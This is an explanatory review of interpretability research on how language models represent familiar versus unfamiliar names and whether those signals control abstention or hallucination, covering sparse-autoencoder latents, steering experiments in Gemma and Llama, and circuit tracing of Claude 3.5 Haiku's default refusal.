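# "Known entity" representations in language models and abstention in short and long answers

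## Background: two ways of asking about the same name

Large language models learn facts about many people, films and places during training, but there are far more about which they learn nothing. When a user asks about one of these unfamiliar names, the model may hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that is wrong or made up. It may instead abstain, which means declining to state something because it lacks the information. Researchers have found internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and have asked whether those signals determine if the model hallucinates or abstains. Most of their experiments use questions with one-word answers, although users often want a paragraph.

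Take Marek Oldenby, who does not exist. One user types "Which sport does Marek Oldenby play?" and another types "Write a paragraph about Marek Oldenby". The right reply to both is that the model has no information about him. But the question asks for a single fact, and one word settles it, while a paragraph might make a dozen claims about his birth, his nationality and his clubs, none of which the user specifically requested. The model could register that it has no facts about Oldenby at any of these places:

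1. The end of the name in the prompt, where the model has taken in all of "Marek Oldenby" for the first time.
2. The end of the instruction, where the whole request is in and the model is about to choose its first word. Chat systems add a few formatting markers here to close the user's turn.
3. The first token (roughly, the first word) of the reply. "Unfortunately" leads towards declining and "Basketball" is already an answer, but a paragraph may well open with "Marek", which commits the model to very little.
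4. Each later claim. Just before a birth year or the name of a club, the model could still hedge, skip the detail or stop.
5. Each new name that the model writes itself. If the paragraph gives Oldenby a coach called Henrik Vasse, the model now has a second unfamiliar name in front of it, and one of its own making.

A one-word answer is over by the third place on the list, so the last two matter almost only for paragraphs. Once the model has written that Oldenby plays handball for a Danish club, it predicts the rest of the reply partly from that sentence. The text now gives Oldenby a nationality and a sport, and a signal that marked him as unfamiliar in the prompt may not look the same three sentences later. Measurements at the start of a reply therefore don't establish what happens later in it.

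### From a name to a vector

A model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A rare surname usually breaks into several of them, so "Oldenby" might become "Old", "en" and "by". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector for each token, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*,

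$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is what attention adds, and $m$ is what the layer's MLP adds (a small network that treats each token separately). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

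Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Its many heads work in parallel, each reading from the residual stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "by" is the first place where the full name can be present, because its vector can collect information from "Marek", "Old" and "en". For the same reason, only the last position of the input has access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The vectors at "by" will differ somewhat between the two requests about Oldenby, even though the name is the same, because the model has already processed "Write a paragraph about" in one case and "Which sport does" in the other.

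Researchers look for properties in these vectors as directions. A direction is a fixed vector $\phi$ in the residual stream, and the projection $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how far an activation $h$ (the vector that the model computes at some layer and token) extends along it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that attention heads and MLPs push up or down as a token passes through the model. One slider might track "athlete", and another might track "a name that the model has facts about". Entity recognition means a signal of the second kind. Researchers can find such directions by comparing average activations for two groups of names, or by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few dictionary vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats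 the assumption that a property lies along a single direction as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. To build one for entity recognition, a researcher collects the activation vectors at the last token of many names, labels each name as familiar or unfamiliar to the model, and trains a small classifier on the labeled vectors. The usual score is the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar name above a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a probe can keep a high AUC on paragraph prompts even if the cut-off that worked for short questions no longer works.

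A probe's ability to read a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that property. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry leftover information that later layers never use, and that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. With invented names, the obvious correlate is spelling, since "Oldenby" is an unusual string of tokens whether or not the model has any way of recognizing names.

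Steering goes further, because it changes the activation and lets the researcher watch the output:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is added. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built their vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, for example "love" and "hate". One could add a "familiar" direction at the "by" of "Oldenby" and see whether the model now names a sport, or add an "unfamiliar" direction at the end of "Michael Jordan" and see whether it declines. One can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it. Adding a large vector may disturb several properties at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the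 information elsewhere. A steering result is therefore good evidence that a direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that output.

### How a model recalls a fact

When a model has facts about a name, it recalls them through a process that is partly missing for Oldenby. The standard account of this process comes from Geva and colleagues, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as canonical, with refinements. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) restates it in three steps for a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

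First, early layers enrich the name by adding many attributes to the vector at its last token, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. When Geva and colleagues translated the vector for "Joe Montana" back into vocabulary tokens, the top tokens included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". In GPT-2, switching off the MLPs in consecutive early layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

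Second, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the position where the model predicts the next token. The experimenters tested this by blocking attention from that position to the name, a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Attention also carries the relation the prompt asks about ("born in the city of") to the same position, but in earlier layers.

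Third, upper layers extract the one attribute that fits the relation, here "Honolulu". In the original experiments, the update from at least one attention layer already had the model's final answer as its top token for 68% of the queries. This suggests that attention heads often extract the attribute as they carry it, rather than in a separate step.

This evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, old models, and only from prompts they completed correctly. The roles of attention and the MLPs also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the last token of the name. The outline of enriching, carrying and extracting doesn't depend on which component does the enriching.

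For Oldenby, the early layers can add little at "by", beyond perhaps a guess from the sound of the name. But the relation still reaches the end of the prompt, and the later layers still run. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) identifies attention heads that attend to the relation and hardly at all to the name, and that promote many attributes of the right kind. When a model is asked which sport someone plays, heads like these would promote the names of sports regardless of who the person is, though less purely so in larger models, according to the paper's preliminary results. That is enough to produce "basketball" for a man who does not exist, because none of the three steps checks whether the enrichment found anything. To abstain, a model needs a further signal that detects the missing information and changes the output, and entity recognition is the leading candidate.

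The request for a paragraph also goes beyond the account, which describes how a model predicts one token from a prompt that already names the relation. "Write a paragraph about Marek Oldenby" names no relation, so the model has to supply each one itself, by writing "He was born in" or "He began his career at", and then complete the phrase. If recall works in paragraphs as it does in single sentences, it would have to run again for every claim, with attention reaching back to a name that may be a hundred tokens earlier, or to a "he" that stands in for it.

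### What counts as abstaining

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and treats it as a spectrum that includes partial forms. It looks at abstention from three perspectives: the query may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values, for instance by causing harm. Only lack of knowledge matters for Oldenby. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "knowledge refusal" for declining a question because the model lacks the knowledge, rather than for safety.

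Abstention is fairly easy to recognise when the question is short. Ferrando and colleagues search replies for stock phrases about lacking information, while *AbstentionBench* (2025) has a second language model judge each reply. Both methods give each reply a single verdict. In *AbstentionBench*, the second model is instructed to count "I don't know" and other clear expressions of uncertainty as abstention, but not a direct answer without sufficient caveats.

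A single decision to answer or abstain works badly for a whole paragraph. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use a sentence about the aviator Amelia Earhart that gives her nationality, profession and exact date of birth. A model could be sure of everything except the day. Declining to give the whole biography would then lose good information, so it is better to drop the date or give only the year. To handle each part separately, they split a reply into atomic claims, short statements that each express one piece of information. *LoGU* (2024) sorts the claims in a long reply into those that outside sources support, those that outside sources refute, and those that the model words as uncertain.

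A model can abstain from a whole reply or from a single claim, and it can abstain from a claim by hedging or by leaving it out. Readers can see a refusal such as "I have no information about Marek Oldenby", and they can see a hedge, but they can't reliably recognize an omission. A biography without a birth date may mean that the model lacked the date or that it was writing a short biography, and someone has to ask for the date separately to find out which. A study that counts only outright refusals will therefore miss most claim-level abstention, which may be the kind one wants for a real but obscure person. Declining the whole paragraph is correct for Oldenby because he is invented, which makes invented names the cleanest test but also a rather special case.

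### The shared-mechanism hypothesis

The simplest hypothesis is that one entity-recognition signal controls abstention for both prompts. If this is right, findings about short questions should also hold for paragraphs. The hypothesis makes four testable predictions.

1. The same signal is present in both formats. A direction that separates Oldenby from familiar athletes when the prompt is a question should also separate him when the prompt asks for a paragraph, and a probe trained on one should work on the other. If the signal is also to govern later claims, it has to be readable where the model makes them. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy, since a signal can be present in both formats and do nothing in one.

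2. Changing the signal changes abstention in both. Pushing it towards "familiar" should make the model name a sport for Oldenby and also write him a biography. Pushing it the other way should make the model decline both requests about Michael Jordan. An effect on the question alone would mean that something else controls the paragraph.

3. Training a model to abstain on short questions works through this signal, by strengthening it or by tying it more tightly to declining. Removing the signal from the trained model should then undo most of what the training achieved. The rival possibility is that training teaches a habit tied to the form of the prompt, in which a brief question with an odd name in it calls for "I don't know". Such a habit could look perfect on short questions and have no bearing on paragraphs.

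4. When a model declines the question about Oldenby but invents the paragraph, the signal is weak at the positions that matter, or it is present and does not reach the output. As it stands this is dangerously accommodating, because almost any failure fits one half or the other. It becomes a real test only if someone measures the signal during the failed paragraph itself and then strengthens it. If abstention returns, weakness was a plausible cause. If the signal was strong all along, the question becomes what blocked or outweighed it, and a model that invents a biography because the instruction to write one wins out needs a different remedy from a model that never registered the name as unfamiliar.

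## Sparse-autoencoder latents for known and unknown entities

A residual-stream vector contains thousands of numbers, none of which need mean anything on its own, so researchers have to search for a direction that represents entity recognition. Comparing the average activations for famous and obscure names gives one candidate, but it mixes together everything that differs between the two groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of candidate directions without labels, and researchers then check which ones respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues did this for Google's Gemma 2 models, and several later studies have tested the directions they found.

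### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $x$, from one layer and one token, and gives every dictionary entry, or latent, a score:

$$p_j(x) = w_j^{\top}x + b_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the encoder vector of latent $j$ and $b_j$ is a constant. A threshold $\theta_j$ then sets low scores to zero and leaves the others as they are:

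$$a_j(x) = \begin{cases} p_j(x) & \text{if } p_j(x) > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 5, a score of 4 gives an activation of 0, while a score of 6 gives an activation of 6. A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up the decoder vectors $d_j$ of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its activation:

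$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The other term counts how many latents fired, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild $x$ from thousands of latents at once, and no single latent would need to represent anything specific. The penalty pushes the SAE to use only a few latents at a time, and in practice many latents respond to something a person can name. Researchers identify what a latent responds to by looking at the text on which it fires.

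The decoder vector $d_j$ also serves as a steering vector, since adding $\alpha d_j$ to the residual stream is like turning up latent $j$. The encoder measures the latent with a different vector, $w_j$, so adding 400 units of $d_j$ may raise the latent's score by much less than 400.

### Choosing latents that work for every kind of name

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its completions with Wikidata. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer.

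These labels describe what one particular model can recall, so the same film may be labeled known for a large model and unknown for a small one. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are rough. A model can guess some attributes of an unfamiliar entity, or miss the few listed attributes of a familiar one. Films also have more chances to pass than players, because films have six attributes and players have three.

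For every name, the researchers ran the activation at its last token through the SAE for each layer. They scored each latent by how much more often it fires on one group than on the other:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which latent $j$ fires. Suppose that a latent fires on 150 of 200 unknown players and on 10 of 200 known ones. Its separation score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. A perfect detector would score 1, and a latent that fires equally often on both groups would score 0. The score for detecting known names is the same subtraction the other way round.

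A latent could do well on players and fail on cities, so the researchers computed the score for each type of entity and ranked latents by their lowest score. Two invented latents show why this matters:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Latent A has the higher mean, but it barely distinguishes known cities from unknown ones. Ranking by the minimum instead selects Latent B, which is worse at detecting unfamiliar players but a better candidate for a general signal. The researchers also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens, to keep only those specific to names.

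In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The latents that separate known from unknown entities across all four entity types are also concentrated in the middle layers. This fits the account of recall in which early layers add attributes to the name, since a latent that depends on whether attributes were added would have to come after those layers. But the latents' position alone doesn't show that they depend on this step.

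The latent selected for unknown entities fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the one selected for known entities fires on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) retested both latents on 800 names that were not used to select them. Both still separated known from unknown names, though far from perfectly, with an AUC of 0.874 for the known latent (layer 13) and 0.745 for the unknown latent (layer 15).

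### Knowledge or unusual spelling?

Like a probe, a latent might merely track how predictable the tokens of a name are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model assigned to the token at that position. The correlation was 0.067 for the known latent in Gemma 2 2B and zero for the unknown latent, so general predictability is a poor explanation. But the latents fire on only about half a percent of tokens, so a correlation over all tokens is weak evidence about whether they respond to how rare a name is compared with other names.

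Songs released after the model's training offer a more direct check, because the model can't know them even though their titles often consist of ordinary words. On 283 such titles, the unknown latent in Gemma 2 2B fired 53% of the time and the known latent 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, the unknown latent fired more often than the known latent, as it should for new songs. However, the unknown latent in Gemma 2 2B did not fire on nearly half of the titles, although some of them may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

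### Steering the chat model

The SAEs come from the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. Chat training encourages declining to answer, so Ferrando and colleagues added the directions they had found in the base model to the chat model. They turned the completions into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and counted the knowledge refusals.

On questions about unknown names, the unmodified model declined some of the time. The researchers then steered with each latent in turn, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the instruction. They report the number of refusals per 100 questions for each type of entity:

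- Adding the unknown latent's direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types. It also made the model decline to give the birthplace of LeBron James.
- Adding the known latent's direction lowered refusals only slightly. In one example, the unsteered model declined to say when Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, was born. After steering, it called him a baseball player and gave a date of birth.
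- Removing the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights reduced refusals by a large amount. For this, the researchers edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that an output $o$ becomes $o - (d^{\top}o)\,d$, with $d$ scaled to length 1. After the edit, no component can write along $d$ at any layer or token.

Steering with ten random latents at the same layers and strengths tested whether any intervention of that size would make the model decline to answer.

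The effects were weaker in the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown names, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers also tested it on known names. Steering with the unknown latent raised refusals and removing the direction lowered them, but the known latent did not reduce refusals. In all these models, it was easier to make the model decline than answer.

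Directions found in the base model also work in the chat model, which Ferrando and colleagues take as evidence that chat training reuses an existing signal. That interpretation is reasonable, but other signals may also contribute, because an SAE trained on the base model can't reveal latents that appear only after chat training.

### What a very large push can show

The steering strength $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation vector, so the added direction makes up more of the steered vector than the original activation does. For Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, the reply changes with the steering strength. Without steering, the reply is that he was born in Berlin. At 100 it is only "Germany", and from 200 to 400 it is a refusal. At 500 the reply describes him as a professional soccer player, although he comes from a list of basketball players,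 and at 700 and above the text starts to break down. In this one example, the strengths that produce a refusal are close to those that produce new false claims.

Che and Li measured how far the steering moves the unknown latent outside its normal range. On questions about unknown names, the latent's score at the name has a median of about 5 and a maximum of 31.7. Adding 400 units of the decoder vector raises the score by 113, to about 118 at the median. They then compared the published steering, applied to 400 questions, with a smaller intervention, applied to another 400 from the same pool, that made edits only at the last token of the name. A language model judged whether each reply gave a substantive answer.

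| Edit | Tokens edited | Latent's score at the name | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first set) | none | about 5 | 33.0% |
| Published steering, $\alpha = 400$ | name to end of prompt | about 118 | 79.0% |
| None (second set) | none | about 5 | 37.0% |
| Set to a high natural value | name only | about 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to the published steering's value | name only | about 117 | 49.0% |

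The published effect is real, but part of its size comes from the scoring method. Che and Li measured 92.3% abstention in the steered replies when they searched for stock phrases, as the original study did, but 79.0% when they used a judge. The judge counted any reply with a substantive answer as an answer, even if it also expressed uncertainty.

Setting the latent to a value it reaches on ordinary prompts raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. The extreme value raised it by 12 points when applied only at the name, compared with 46 points when the steering continued to the end of the prompt. These two results come from different sets of questions, but the abstention rates before steering were similar. Most of the published effect therefore seems to come from steering the tokens after the name, where the model is about to choose its first word.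 A direction that pushes the model towards declining at that point may not be how an unfamiliar name normally leads it to decline.

Raising the unknown latent may have had little effect on these unknown names because it was already active for them. Che and Li's next test addresses this possibility. They paired 148 questions about known names with 148 similar questions about unknown names, and the chat model's abstention rate was 27.7 percentage points higher for the unknown names. They then copied the unknown latent's value from each unknown name into its known partner. If the latent fully accounted for the gap, abstention on the known names should have risen by about as much, but it rose by 3.4 points, or 12% of the gap. Copying the value the other way removed 7% of the gap. For the known latent, the corresponding shares were 5% and 20%. None of these four effects is clearly different from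 zero.

The information does seem to be present at the name. Che and Li asked about the same things under common and rare names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying the whole activation vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known latent's value recovered none, so whatever helps the model at that token is elsewhere in the vector.

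Che and Li repeated the copying test with a different direction, the average activation for unknown names minus the average for known names, and it did better than the SAE latents. In the Gemma chat model, copying its value into known names reproduced 27% of the gap in abstention, and resetting it on unknown names removed 61%. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying reproduced 89% but resetting removed only 7%, perhaps because Llama has the same information elsewhere. Entity recognition at the name can affect abstention at ordinary strengths, but the two published latents capture little of that effect.

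This doesn't explain why refusals fell so much when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown latent's direction from the weights. Their edit acts at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li reset the latent at one layer and token. Che and Li found a similar contrast with a separate direction for refusing on instruction. Zeroing it at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The weight edit may therefore work mostly by blocking later steps towards a refusal. It is good evidence that the direction matters somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show that the latent's value at the name matters.

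### Less attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also studied recall in Gemma 2 2B by identifying the attention heads that carry a name's attributes forward. They ran the model on an unknown name, replaced one part of its activations with the matching part from a known name, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known name's answer. The two heads they examined most closely promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic".

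These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. To set its attention to an earlier token, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token. It computes the key from the token's residual stream, so a direction in a name's activation can change how much the head attends to the name. The heads attended less to a known name when the researchers added the unknown latent's direction at its last token, and more to an unknown name when they added the known latent's direction.

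To check this across many heads, they compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The known latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent did in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models, and in seven of ten for Llama. The unknown latent lowered attention significantly more than the random latent did in all ten comparisons for Llama and nine of ten for Gemma 2 2B, but in only one of ten for Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown latent did much better in Gemma 2 9B.

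This comparison used steering strengths of 100 for Gemma and 20 for Llama, much smaller than those in the refusal experiment. By Che and Li's conversion, a strength of 100 would raise the unknown latent's score by about 28, which puts a typical unknown name near the top of the natural range. The objection about extreme values therefore applies less to the attention result. That result also explains less about abstention, because recalling fewer facts does not by itself make a model decline to answer.

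The same directions also change what the model says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Steering with the unknown latent shifted the scores towards "No" for known names, and steering with the known latent shifted them slightly towards "Yes" for unknown ones. "Yes" scored higher than "No" for unknown names even without steering, so what the model says it knows is a poor guide to which entities it recognizes.

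### A separate latent for wrong answers

A model can recognize a name and still get the requested fact wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran another search, this time for latents that predict errors. They dropped every question that the chat model declined and divided the rest into correct and incorrect answers. They also moved the measurement from the name to the last word of the marker that opens the model's turn, where the model has read the whole question. Since latents may fire on both groups, they compared how strongly each one fires:

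$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{correct}} - \mu_j^{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_j^{\text{correct}})^2/n^{\text{correct}} + (\sigma_j^{\text{error}})^2/n^{\text{error}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a latent's average activation, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of answers. A $t_j$ far from zero means that the groups' averages differ by more than expected from the scatter within each group. As before, the researchers looked for latents that separated the groups for every type of entity.

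The best latent, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, predicts errors with an AUC of 0.732, so it would still miss many of them. This test excluded questions about players because the model declined almost all of them. On web text, the latent activates where information is missing, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation, a game test whose makers have yet to name the platforms, or a patient whose condition nobody has disclosed. It seems to represent a broader idea of "unknown" than an unfamiliar name, and it comes from a different position and model than the entity latents.

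The researchers did not steer with this latent, so it may predict errors without affecting them. Work on other SAE latents gives some reason for caution about assuming an effect. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes switching off, one at a time, 300 latents chosen partly because their activity correlated with whether answers were correct. On average, switching one off changed calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) by about 0.01 percentage points.

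### Other datasets and languages

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, trained an SAE for a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found a middle-layer latent that also separates known from unknown names, with an AUC of 0.814 across entity types. Simple probes scored 0.859 and 0.887, a difference small enough to be chance, though an SAE latent may be easier to interpret than a probe. Steering with the latent did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline.

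The data used to choose a latent also matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) selected Gemma 2 latents that predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, then tested them on questions about the age of a person, either a celebrity such as Gerard Butler or someone unfamiliar. A few of the latents selected at layer 31 also worked on these questions. Those selected at layer 20 mostly failed, although other latents in that layer worked well. Evidently, a latent that detects when a passage lacks the answer does not always detect an unfamiliar name, so a search based on one kind of missing information can miss latents for the other.

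Most evidence from other languages comes from methods other than SAEs. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that true and false statements in several languages separate along much the same direction in Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests shared structure across languages, but it is not direct evidence about entity recognition, because a model can recognize a name and still misjudge a statement about it.

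*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) examined how four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters represent the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Probes separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.99. A measure of how concentrated activity is across neurons, which needs no labels, separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUC of at least 0.96, so the odd spellings of invented names can't be the whole explanation.

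These Polish models nevertheless almost never declined to answer. Out of 2,520 answers about athletes, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply. A model can therefore have a very clear familiarity signal and hardly use it to abstain. His probes also worked well across types of name, except when the wording of the question changed too. Questions about cities began with "What is" rather than the "Who is" used for people. When he gave both the same opening, probes trained on writers recognized familiar cities almost perfectly. Changing one word can disrupt a probe, so a probe that works on questions may not work on requests for a paragraph.

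Steering has been tested less broadly across languages. One researcher compared English and Arabic prompts in the Gemma 2 2B base model using transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce what an MLP computes. He took the 4,697 features active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about an invented Michael Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice the features' normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, it fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, the equivalent features raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal strength but lowered it to 5.2% at twice that strength.

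So a strength that works in English can be too high in Arabic. But the experiment is weak evidence about entity recognition, because the thousands of features specific to Jordan will include features for his sport as well as his familiarity. Switching off the 106 features that fired on three famous names and on none of the invented ones hardly affected the prediction. The base model also doesn't normally decline to answer, so the test can't show whether a familiarity signal controls abstention in Arabic.

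### One fact per prompt

Every prompt that Ferrando and colleagues used for recall or refusal calls for a single fact, but the latents can detect a name before the model has any sign of how much it will have to write. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the relation, and a token can draw only on earlier ones. The activation at "Men" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "was directed by" or becomes a long article about the film.

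The refusal results depend much more on the format. A question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" shows before the film's name that the user wants one fact, and the steering continues through the tokens where the model computes its first word. Steering the model towards refusal at that point can determine an entire one-fact reply, but most of the claims in a paragraph come later. Ferrando and colleagues did not measure the latents at those later claims, and neither did Che and Li, who used the same short-question format.

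## Circuit tracing of the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Gemma experiments measured a signal at the name and counted refusals in the reply, but they revealed little about the steps in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their account, Haiku declines to answer questions by default and answers only when recognition of the subject switches that default off.

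### Building an attribution graph

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute. Its dictionary entries, which the researchers call features, each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

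$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets scores below a threshold to zero, as in SAEs. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

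Replacing the MLPs with these estimates changes the model's behavior. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder reproduced the original's top token on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes". They also record how much each token attended to each earlier one, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its vectors, and hold both fixed. The patched model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

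$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target. A feature's score before the threshold is the sum of everything that flows into it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature promoting "I can't answer" has a threshold of 2. When the question is about an unfamiliar name, the feature receives +6 from features that detect a dialogue, +4 from features for unfamiliar names, and −3 from weakly active features for known answers. The total is 7, so the feature fires. When the name is famous, the +6 remains, the +4 disappears, and the known-answer features contribute −12. The total is −6, so the feature does not fire.

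A full graph can have millions of these connections, so the researchers prune it. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behavior the graph explains by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand, which is why Lindsey and colleagues write about "can't answer" features in the plural.

### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph takes attention as given. It can show what information moved from a name to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to the name. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the prompt, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. In studies of entity recognition, attribution graphs therefore miss at least one plausible mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues found that their known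 and unknown directions change how much a model attends to a name.

Graphs also show only active features. In the invented example, the graph for the famous name would omit both the "can't answer" feature and the −12 that suppressed it. This is a problem when explaining why a model hallucinated instead of declining. The researchers worked around it by comparing similar prompts about a known and an unknown name and examining every feature active on at least one of them.

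Error nodes are a third gap, because they have no inputs or readable meaning and tracing stops at them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show why Haiku refused. Lindsey and colleagues warn that obscure entities cause the same problem, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them.

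A transcoder may reproduce every output perfectly but compute it differently from the model. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Michael Batkin: declining by default

Michael Batkin is an invented name. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku guesses "Pickleball", as a text predictor would. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, Haiku apologizes and says it cannot find a definitive record of him.

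Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the first token of that apology, "I". Anthropic trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so this token is a good proxy for the initial decision to decline. The graph has two competing pathways:

1. Features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports. This pathway would produce an answer whoever the question was about.
2. Features that fire on almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features. The tokens "Michael", "Bat" and "kin", together with a feature for first names, activate unfamiliar-name features, which add to the "can't answer" features. These promote the apology, and their contribution outweighs that of the sports pathway.

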